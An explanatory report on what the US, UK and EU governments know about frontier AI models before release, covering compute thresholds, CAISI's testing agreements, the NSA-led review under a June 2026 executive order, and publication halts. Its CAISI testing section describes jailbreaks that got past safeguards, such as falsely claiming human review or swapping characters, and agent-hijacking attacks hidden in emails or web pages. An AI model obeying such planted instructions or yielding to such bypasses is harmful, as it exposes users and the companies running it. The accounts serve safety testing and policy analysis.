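# What Governments Know About Frontier AI Models Before Release

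## Models before release, and what a government can know about them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead in building such models, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank. Other American firms and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also developing them.

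A company has its newest model for weeks or months before the public does. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and that it would not offer the model to the public, largely for this reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model records that staff had by then been using a version of it for six weeks.

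Governments have a few ways of learning about a model in that interval. Companies let government laboratories test some models, laws in some places require companies to report them, company staff brief officials, and intelligence agencies can collect information on their own. What governments can learn in these ways depends on how far along the model is.

### From plan to product

A language model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program uses to compute the next piece of text from the text so far. Before the file exists, the company plans a training run. It chooses the number of parameters, gathers the text and sets aside the computer chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask companies to estimate the size of a run before starting it, since reserving that much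 hardware takes planning. There is no model to test at this stage, but the company may have a fair idea of how it will perform, because it can extrapolate from smaller models it has already trained.

The long main training run is called pretraining. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each from the ones before it, while the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage, including its knowledge of programming and how software fails. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin when this run starts, and treats whatever the company does to the model afterwards as work on the same model. Engineers save snapshots of the model during the run and can test them. Anthropic reports "early indications" in the training of Mythos Preview that the model would be very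 strong, but doesn't say when they appeared.

After pretraining, a model can reliably do little except continue text. The company then uses post-training to teach it to follow instructions, use software tools, work through long problems and refuse dangerous requests. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey by an international group of scientists, found that developers increasingly try to improve capabilities at this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A test of an early snapshot can therefore miss much of what the finished model will do.

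By this point the company may have several versions of one model. Anthropic, for example, makes a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which are the training and filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Testers need that version to find out the worst the model could do, and the version with safeguards to find out what a customer could get out of it.

Internal use, a company's use of its own unreleased model, often begins before training ends. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) expected that the most advanced systems would exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some might never be released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal use more broadly, to include any model that does privileged work for its developer, such as writing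 training code, even if customers can use it too. Before letting its staff at large use Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It had not done this for any earlier model. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

In a limited release, only chosen outsiders get access. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it was offering Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. A public release opens a model to anyone with an account or, if the company publishes the parameters, to anyone with the hardware to run it. A company can also release one model in more than one form. Anthropic (2026) describes its later Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of a single new model.

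By the time a company's staff are working with a model, it can usually do most of what it will later be known for. Release opens it to outside users and puts a price on it. Some things change late. The Mythos Preview that staff received in February was an early version, and outsiders often find uses for a model that its makers never tried. But an agency that first sees a model a few weeks before release sees it before the public does and well after the company's engineers.

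### Training compute

One number is available before the model itself is. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and several laws use it as a threshold. The European Commission gives the usual estimate for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another four operations. A model with 10¹² parameters (a trillion) and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens (twenty trillion) therefore needs

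6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is twelve times the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk".

One can also calculate the same total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reach. If the company has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at half its peak (close to what the Commission assumes in one of its own examples), the run would take 4.8 million seconds, or about eight weeks. Companies closely guard the size of a model and of its training text, which the first method needs, but an outsider might learn the number of chips and the length of the run from whoever operates the data centre.

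Compute tracks capability only loosely. The formula holds for "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and if each token used a tenth of the trillion parameters, the estimate would fall to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The Commission also leaves out the computation that went into a "parent" model from which another model learns by imitation, so a small model can gain much of a large one's skill while its reported compute stays modest. Post-training can add little compute but considerably improve what a model can do in one field. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, and it accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent. An agency with a compute figure knows that a large model is coming, but it needs test results, its own or someone else's, to learn what the model can do.

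### Four kinds of knowledge

An agency can be well informed about a model in one respect and ignorant in others. It may know that the model exists, what it can do, how well the company protects it, or what the company plans to do with it. Protection includes both security against theft, which depends on who could copy the parameter file, and safeguards against misuse, which depend on how easily a user can get past the model's refusals. The company's plans include whether it will sell the model, keep it, or use it to help build the next one.

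A government can know that a model exists without knowing what it can do, who can copy it or when it will be released. Suppose a company named Northlight is training a model named Heron. The law requires Northlight to report large training runs, so it files a form with the start date and the amount of computation, 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The officials who read the form know that Heron exists and roughly how big it is. They do not know whether Heron can break into a bank's network, and Northlight does not know either while the run is under way. The form also omits that several hundred employees and a contractor can copy the parameters, and that Northlight plans to keep Heron for its own researchers until the following year.

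Three months later, Northlight lets a government laboratory test a snapshot of Heron over a network connection, and the testers find that it can indeed break into the bank. The laboratory now knows what Heron can do, but its staff see only Heron's answers, so they still cannot tell who has access to Northlight's servers. If a confidentiality agreement keeps the laboratory from sharing its results, the officials with the form learn nothing from the test, so "the government knows" can mean that only one office knows.

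Charnock and colleagues similarly sort the facts that companies should disclose about internally used models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Their sample questions include how long the model works without a human steering it, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how many employees have access.

They also explain why companies withhold different kinds of information. A compute figure could alert rivals to a new training run. A description of the safeguards could help an attacker get round them, and an admission that humans supervise the model only lightly could bring bad publicity or a regulator's attention. Charnock and colleagues propose short public summaries, with the details going to regulators and trusted outsiders in confidence. Their proposal would largely address the worry about rivals but, as they concede, would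 do less to address the worry about regulators, who would read the details.

### The agencies

Six bodies recur in the record, four of them American.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, and until 2025 its name was the US AI Safety Institute. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and companies work with it voluntarily, as NIST states.
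- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence service, part of the Defense Department. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives its director the decision on which models have cyber skills above a classified threshold. Such a model is a "covered frontier model".
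- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps to protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The order gives it a share in designing the review of covered models.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Commerce Department's export controls, which the department applied to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026.
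- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before and after release. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year. It belonged to the science ministry until a reorganisation in July 2026, described in the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, assigned it to the Cabinet Office.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more than 125 staff. It can evaluate models, request information from companies and apply sanctions, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. It has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms.

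The AI Office can demand information by law. CAISI's testing and the NSA-led review rest on companies' consent, at least on paper.

### Weighing the evidence

Much of what these agencies know is classified or commercially confidential. The public record has large gaps and consists of official texts, company statements and press reports, which deserve different degrees of trust.

An official text is the best evidence of what an agency may do, but it often does not show what the agency has done. The June order allows companies to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, the organisations allowed to use it ahead of general release. The order does not require companies to do this, and it does not show that any have. Paraphrases tend to leave this out. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*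 (2026), a summary by party staff at the House Republican Policy Committee, says the order "will provide" the government with an "early look" at certain models. Official announcements of completed work are stronger evidence of what an agency has done. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. It does not name the models, so readers cannot tell from it whether CAISI had tested a particular one.

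A company can report reliably on what it gave the government, but not on how officials interpreted it. When OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, it said that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" to the US government beforehand and was limiting the launch at the government's request. The Center for American Progress quotes the statement in full. The statement covers two of the four kinds of knowledge, capabilities and plans, but not how early the preview came or how detailed it was. OpenAI also stood to gain from the statement, because a company gets less of the blame for a delay the government requested.

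Press reports fill many of the gaps. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The administration has not published its framework for reviewing covered models, so the account that officials finished it in early August also comes from press reports. When a report relies on unnamed sources, readers cannot judge how close those sources were to events or why they talked. Such a report is more credible if a second outlet confirms it through its own sources or if a later official act is consistent with it. Commentary should be distinguished from the facts it uses. "De facto licensing" is the think tank's interpretation, in an article that urges Congress to act, but anyone can check the article's dates and quotations.

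Public silence from a government or a company does not show whether the government knows about a model. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* explains that the NSA's benchmark is classified, which keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. It predicts that companies will learn their own models' scores but the public will not. The public record could therefore look the same whether the NSA had found a model dangerous or had never heard of it. Similarly, a company may publish nothing because it has told officials nothing or because it is bound by a confidentiality agreement.

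## Testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI tests models with the consent of the companies that make them, each of which has signed an agreement with it. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems.

### The agreements

The first two agreements date from 29 August 2024, when the center was still called the US AI Safety Institute and was about six months old. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding, a document setting out how two parties intend to work together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes joint research and access to "major new models" before and after their public release. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the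 institute would also suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, points out that such memoranda are not legally binding. The word "major" also leaves room for judgement about which models the institute can access.

Elon Musk's company xAI was the next to sign, by March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). At the time, Musk's cost-cutting drive in the federal government was threatening the institute. The institute survived, and in June 2025 Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a narrower job. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to evaluate foreign models as well as American ones.

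On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST called them new, though this was at least xAI's second. NIST also said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy programme. A spokesperson confirmed that this included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose deals were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. At least one of the renegotiated agreements was many months old by then, since OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions a newly signed, updated agreement with CAISI.

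Both announcements summarise the agreements without reproducing them, so outsiders can only roughly compare the old terms with the new. The 2024 announcement refers to safe and trustworthy AI, while the 2026 one refers to national security and "the state of international AI competition" and mentions testing in classified environments. Both agreements centre on the same exchange, in which the government gets early access and the company gets technical feedback.

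Companies have their own reasons to sign. They get free testing by people who may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that company staff are not cleared to know. They also get to look responsible. A security manager quoted in SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) says that alarm about AI threats also increases demand for AI security products. In May 2026 companies had a further incentive, because the press had just reported that the White House was considering mandatory reviews.

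### Where Meta stands

On 23 June the New York Times reported that Meta, which had launched a model called Muse Spark in April, was the only major US developer without an agreement to submit its models for voluntary review, and that the administration was pressing it by email to do so. According to Reuters, the Times cited four people familiar with the confidential request. SecureWorld had overlooked Meta in May when it wrote that every major US frontier developer was now taking part.

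Several outlets carried the story, including The Next Web, where *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) called Meta the last holdout. They were all repeating the Times, so they add no independent evidence. But Meta itself in effect confirmed on the record that it did not yet have an agreement. A spokesperson, Francis Brennan, told the Times that the company was still "working through the details" and expected to reach one, according to Quartz (2026).

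Six weeks later, Meta attended the White House meeting of 4 August at which officials went through the draft review framework for covered frontier models, according to unnamed sources cited by Fortune (2026). Attending did not commit Meta to anything, and the framework is separate from CAISI's agreements. The evidence therefore shows that Meta had no agreement with CAISI in late June and was in talks with the government over the summer, but it does not show that Meta later signed one.

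### How a test runs

A test starts with the company giving CAISI access to a model, and NIST says that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. They do this because testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. Suppose that Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, can correctly answer 80 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus, but its safeguards make it refuse 90 of them. Testers would record at most ten correct answers from the customer version, but 80 with the safeguards removed.

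Anthropic described its work with CAISI and UK AISI in a September 2025 post. It gave the testers several configurations of its systems, from unprotected models to fully protected ones, including prototypes of safeguards it had not yet deployed. It also gave them documents on how the safeguards worked and live scores from its classifiers, the separate programs that scan conversations for dangerous content. This access, which an attacker would not have, lets a small team find flaws in weeks that might take outsiders much longer to find, but outsiders would not necessarily have found all the same flaws.

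CAISI works with other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the Commerce Department set up in November 2024 with the institute as chair. Its first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their scientists can judge whether a model's answer on the subject is correct, which few people elsewhere are able or allowed to do. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may join the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

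An ordinary evaluation needs only a network connection to the company's servers. The 2026 agreements also support tests in classified environments, where testers can use secret material, such as an unpublished software flaw or a detail of weapon design, without exposing it. NIST does not say how often classified tests have taken place, or whether any company has handed over a model's parameters for them.

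CAISI, under its old name, published the two clearest accounts of its tests jointly with the British institute in late 2024. The first was on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and the second was on o1, which OpenAI released in full on 5 December. Both tests covered the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The Claude test also covered safeguards.

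The testers assessed cyberattack ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model had to find a short string of text, the flag, inside a simulated computer system. A supporting program let the model type commands, read the output and try something else. Producing the flag showed that the model had broken in, so nobody needed to grade its work. Of 40 public exercises, o1 solved 18 (45 percent) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 percent).

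o1's lead of four exercises out of 40 is small. If the 40 were a random sample of all such exercises, each score would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and chance alone could produce a gap of ten points. But o1 also solved every exercise that any of the other models had solved, plus three cryptography exercises that none of them had, which is harder to attribute to luck. Officials can also use the comparison to see what an unreleased model would add to the tools that attackers already have, which is usually what they need to know.

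In biology, the testers asked the models questions about laboratory work, such as handling DNA sequences, and in some tests also gave them specialist software. For software development, they had the models do programming tasks, including improving the code of other AI systems. To test Claude's safeguards, the US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. They worked in most cases. According to the report on the test, researchers had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

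A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to a better one. The US institute demonstrated this in January 2025 with a study of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The agent ran on the same upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in an existing public test succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the strongest of the testers' new attacks succeeded 81 percent of the time against the unchanged model. Such results give a lower bound on the risk, and how close that bound is to the actual risk depends on the testers' skill and time.

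At the end, the findings go back to the company. The institutes gave Anthropic their results before it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two cases from 2025 show what companies have done with such feedback, both of them known mainly from the companies' own accounts:

- CAISI's work with Anthropic showed that users could get past its safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic fixed these weaknesses, as SecureWorld notes. The company's post adds that a more elaborate jailbreak, which worked across many topics, led it to restructure the safeguards instead of patching a single hole.
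- OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf, before its launch in July 2025. CAISI used this to learn how the system was built, and then attacked the released product. It found two new flaws, at first thought them useless because of OpenAI's other defences, and then worked out how to combine them with a hijacking attack. The combination took control of the agent's computer session in about half of attempts. OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

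Companies choose which flaws to publicise, and they had already fixed these. The accounts are good evidence that CAISI's testers are capable and that companies sometimes act on what they find, but they don't show how often a company has received a finding and left the problem unfixed.

### How many days before release

The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 do not give start dates for the testing. They describe it as done in a limited period with finite resources, and call the findings preliminary. Anthropic signed its agreement 54 days before it released the upgraded Sonnet, and OpenAI signed 98 days before it released o1. If the US testers started only after the agreements were signed, they had at most those 54 and 98 days to test the models. They probably had much less time, because the companies were still training and adjusting the models during those weeks.

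OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 records that CAISI received early access and tested the model's safeguards and its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, but it too omits the number of days. Anthropic's 2025 post refers to access at various stages of development. These documents show that testers have seen models before the public has, sometimes while the safeguards were still prototypes, but they don't establish that CAISI routinely gets a month, or even two weeks.

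Running 40 ready-made exercises may take testers a day or two. Finding an attack that succeeds 81 percent of the time takes longer, because people have to study the system, fail and try again. The testers may also be testing an early snapshot instead of the model the company eventually sells.

### More than forty evaluations

On 5 May 2026, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations. There is little reason to doubt the count, but it doesn't show how many models were tested before release. The preceding sentence in the announcement covers both tests before release and assessments afterwards, so some of the 40 may have been done after release. NIST also does not define "evaluation", so three tests of one model, for cyberattacks, biology and safeguards, could count as one or three.

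Some of CAISI's published work concerns models that anyone could already download. The best-known example is its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the evaluation. CAISI tested the DeepSeek models only after their release, and it has no agreement with the company for earlier access.

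NIST's remark that some of the tested models were still unreleased is more informative. It shows that in May 2026 the US government had first-hand results from completed tests of at least two models that the public could not use, because they were still inside the companies or in limited release.

### What the agreements do not give

CAISI cannot require companies to share their models. A company that has signed no agreement, such as Meta as of June 2026, owes it no access, and one that has signed a non-binding memorandum could withhold a model without breaking the law. The company would lose goodwill, and perhaps government contracts. This informal pressure would be weakest for a model the company does not plan to sell. Access to "major new models" before "their public release" also does not clearly extend to a model that will never be released.

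The announced terms also do not include training plans. They concern evaluation and research, which need a model that already exists. They do not require a company to tell CAISI that a large training run is about to start, how much computation it will use, or what the company expects from the result. Staff may well mention these things in conversation, but the company then decides when CAISI hears about them. The terms also do not cover who can copy the parameters or what the company's own researchers do with the model, so even a thorough test leaves CAISI without much of the information about how the model is protected and most of the information about the company's plans.

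CAISI cannot veto a model's release. In October 2024, its testers used public jailbreaks to get past most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards and told Anthropic, which chose to release the model. That choice was defensible, because the model was not very dangerous by later standards and its competitors had the same weakness. When the US government did want to restrict a model, in June 2026, it used export controls, which a different part of the Commerce Department administers.

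Defenders of the voluntary arrangement can argue that it gets more out of companies than a legal duty would, because companies more readily give models without safeguards, internal documents and daily contact with engineers to a technical partner than to a regulator that might fine them. The 2025 cases partly support this, but they involve companies that wanted the help, and a voluntary system is weakest with companies that don't. SecureWorld proposes judging CAISI by whether its assessments change what companies release, and how, rather than by how many models it has tested. The public evidence of such changes is limited to a few repaired safeguards, and there is no known case of CAISI's findings stopping a release.

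### Staff, money and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. That is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements does not give a headcount, but the budget suggests a rough maximum. If one employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space, $10 million pays for 40 people, less than half the size of UK AISI's technical staff, and leaves nothing for computing. Experts borrowed from the TRAINS agencies make up some of the difference, if their own agencies can spare them.

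The unit has also been unstable. Axios reported that in March 2025 most of its staff were probationary, meaning recently hired and easy to dismiss, and that support in Congress and the industry spared it from that spring's cuts. SecureWorld notes that it still lacks permanent legal standing, so an administration could reshape or close it without asking Congress to repeal a law. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, became its director but lost the job after four days, when White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

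By October the unit had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains that President Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The older name, CAISI, is clearer for the whole period.

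Control of CAISI was also shifting toward the White House. The administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISI. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the transfer was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All of these sources are unnamed, but The Information and the Associated Press appear to have found them separately, and their accounts are consistent.

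Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the unit more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because being close to decision-makers gets test results to them faster but also makes it easier for them to ask for different results.

### The halt to publication

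On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Lutnick had already asked Cairncross in the spring to help run CAISI, according to The Information.

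CAISI was reportedly told to hold its reports because the government was putting the executive order of 2 June into effect. It was to keep testing models and working with other agencies in the meantime. The directive also came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a report that an unreleased model is worth stealing, and attackers could follow a detailed account of a jailbreak until the company fixes the flaw.

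That argument applies to only part of what CAISI published. The DeepSeek evaluation described models that were already on the internet. The 2024 joint reports came out after the companies had released the models, and they gave scores and methods but no instructions for misuse. Withholding only the dangerous details would have addressed the worry about misuse while keeping the rest public.

There may also have been a dispute over which agency was responsible for testing. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that the June order divided the testing of covered models among several security agencies and did not give CAISI the central role. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought the order assigned a new group to work CAISI was already doing. The NSA and CISA had been members of CAISI's own taskforce since 2024, which supports their view. Liz Huston,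 a White House spokeswoman, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

CAISI kept testing models after it stopped publishing reports, so the halt does not appear to have reduced what the government knows, but it limited what anyone else can check. Independent researchers can no longer look for mistakes in CAISI's methods, and the public has to rely on what companies choose to put in their system cards about the government's tests of their products. The Associated Press found that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then, according to press reports, officials had finished the review framework, which removed at least part of the stated reason for the pause. CAISI was still not publishing in November.

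## The review led by the National Security Agency since June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, opened a second channel through which security agencies can see certain models before release. CAISI has only a small part in it. Section 3 assigns the design of the review to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, and several White House offices.

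### The benchmark and the NSA director's decision

The three agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish two pieces of work. One was a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's skill at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model counts as covered. According to the text on the White House website, the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) and Tech Policy Press both take it to mean that the director also decides which models have reached the threshold. On either reading, the director must consult the others but doesn't need their agreement.

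Whether a model is covered can depend on when it is tested. Suppose the benchmark consists of 100 simulated networks, and a model is covered if it breaks into at least 60 of them. Heron, the invented model from the earlier examples, breaks into 50 as a snapshot in July and 70 after post-training in September. It would be covered only in September.

Secrecy keeps companies from training their models on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores worthless. It also keeps them from running the tests themselves. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may have to approach the government before it knows whether its model is covered.

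A company can decline to give the government access to a model, but it cannot opt out of the NSA's designation, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted on the day of the signing. This matters mainly after release, when the NSA can test the model much as any customer could. To run its benchmark on an unreleased model, the NSA normally needs the company's help. The order attaches no restriction to covered status. Covered status makes a model eligible for the rest of the scheme and for a separate programme to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities use such models for defence where appropriate.

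### Thirty days before what

The agencies' other task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company can use it to ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose trusted partners. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the company plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which happens before the public release.

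Many summaries blur this. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), for example, describes companies submitting models up to 30 days before public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for members of Congress, keeps the order's wording. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) keeps its substance, explaining that a narrower release to trusted partners follows the government's period of access.

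The difference can amount to weeks. If Northlight, Heron's developer, plans to give the model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, 30 days before the partners and 61 days before the public. But 30 days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so Northlight could hand Heron over on 28 September and still be taking part.

In May, The Information reported that an earlier draft had a longer window, with companies sharing models up to 90 days before public release. It cited people familiar with a White House briefing. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version of the draft, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*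 (Lennett, 2026) describes the two as nearly identical. These descriptions can both be right if the final order kept the draft's structure but shortened the window.

The cut from 90 days to 30 is also smaller than it looks, because the 90 days are counted back from public release and the 30 days from when partners get the model. If partners get it two months before the public does, the government can first see it about 90 days before public release. If they get it one week before, the government can first see it at most 37 days before public release.

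### What the press has reported of the framework

An unnamed White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The government confirmed this in October, when it listed the records it was withholding in a lawsuit. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) from the small news site Bot Mutiny.

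The public accounts of its contents come from unnamed people who knew about the White House's meetings with companies on 4 August. The fullest is Axios' *Scoop*, which reports these terms:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that the company keeps its parameters to itself, and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither the capabilities nor the risks.
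- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them once they are released.
- During the 30-day review the models stay in high-security environments. Employees' access is limited, and detailed logs record who uses them.
- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge of it.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to share models that were as close to public release as possible, instead of early versions.

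Part of this account matches the order, which calls for protection against cyberattack and insider risk, and that makes it more credible. The definition is harder to match, because the order bases coverage on cyber capabilities, whereas "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies widened the review or only used a looser phrase. Axios also does not say whose employees face limits. If the limits applied to the company's own staff, the review would interrupt internal use for up to a month, a heavy burden for a voluntary scheme. They more likely apply to government staff, since the order's protections concern models the government has access to.

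There is more evidence that open models are excluded. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reported that the White House had told major developers about the exclusion. The same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said at a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal, adds that officials were considering whether to include open models later.

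The commercial argument for leaving out open models is that a review could slow American developers while Chinese developers released theirs without restriction. But an open model is as hidden as a closed one until its developer publishes the parameters, and after that nobody can recall it. Early warning is therefore more useful for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. Leaving out open models matters less as long as the most dangerous models are closed.

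### What late submission leaves out

The advice to submit models close to release makes sense for testing, since an early snapshot can differ greatly from the product. Submitting fewer early versions also leaves fewer copies for a spy to steal. Both are plausible reasons for the advice, but the press accounts do not include the reasons officials gave.

The drawback is that officials then learn little from the review about earlier stages. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days when the company announced its limited release on 7 April 2026. If the framework had existed and Anthropic had given the government the full 30 days, officials would have received the model on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff. With one week's access, they would have received it five weeks after the staff. In both cases they would have missed the period in training when Anthropic saw its first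 signs that the model would be unusually strong.

A company could still talk to officials much earlier. The order lets it ask about models "under development", and it could describe a training run without handing anything over. The government would then know that a model exists and roughly what the company expects of it. But the reported terms concern the handling of finished or nearly finished models and do not commit a company to talking earlier.

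Late access also leaves less time to act on a bad result. If testers discover on day 25 of 30 that a model can take over a power station's control systems, the company has five days to fix the problem before its planned release to partners. Officials then have to ask for a delay or accept the risk. With a snapshot from three months earlier, they would have been less certain about the final model but would have had more time to prepare, for instance by warning power station operators.

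### The NSA as examiner and user

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, in August 2026, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One. He also said that many conversations were under way in the industry, especially with frontier companies.

This is a rare on-the-record statement on the subject by a senior official, and it establishes what the agency wants. Kosiba did not name the companies, list the models that the NSA uses, or say whether any developer had let it use an unreleased one. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it for security testing. Using the company's service can simply mean buying a product already on sale. The article also notes that his remarks did not show the pre-release programme to be fully operational.

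Kosiba may have been thinking of the NSA's own work as much as of the review. A separate national security directive from June required intelligence and defence agencies to form close partnerships with the industry and to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally. They said the agency was using it to test the defences of US military networks, and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

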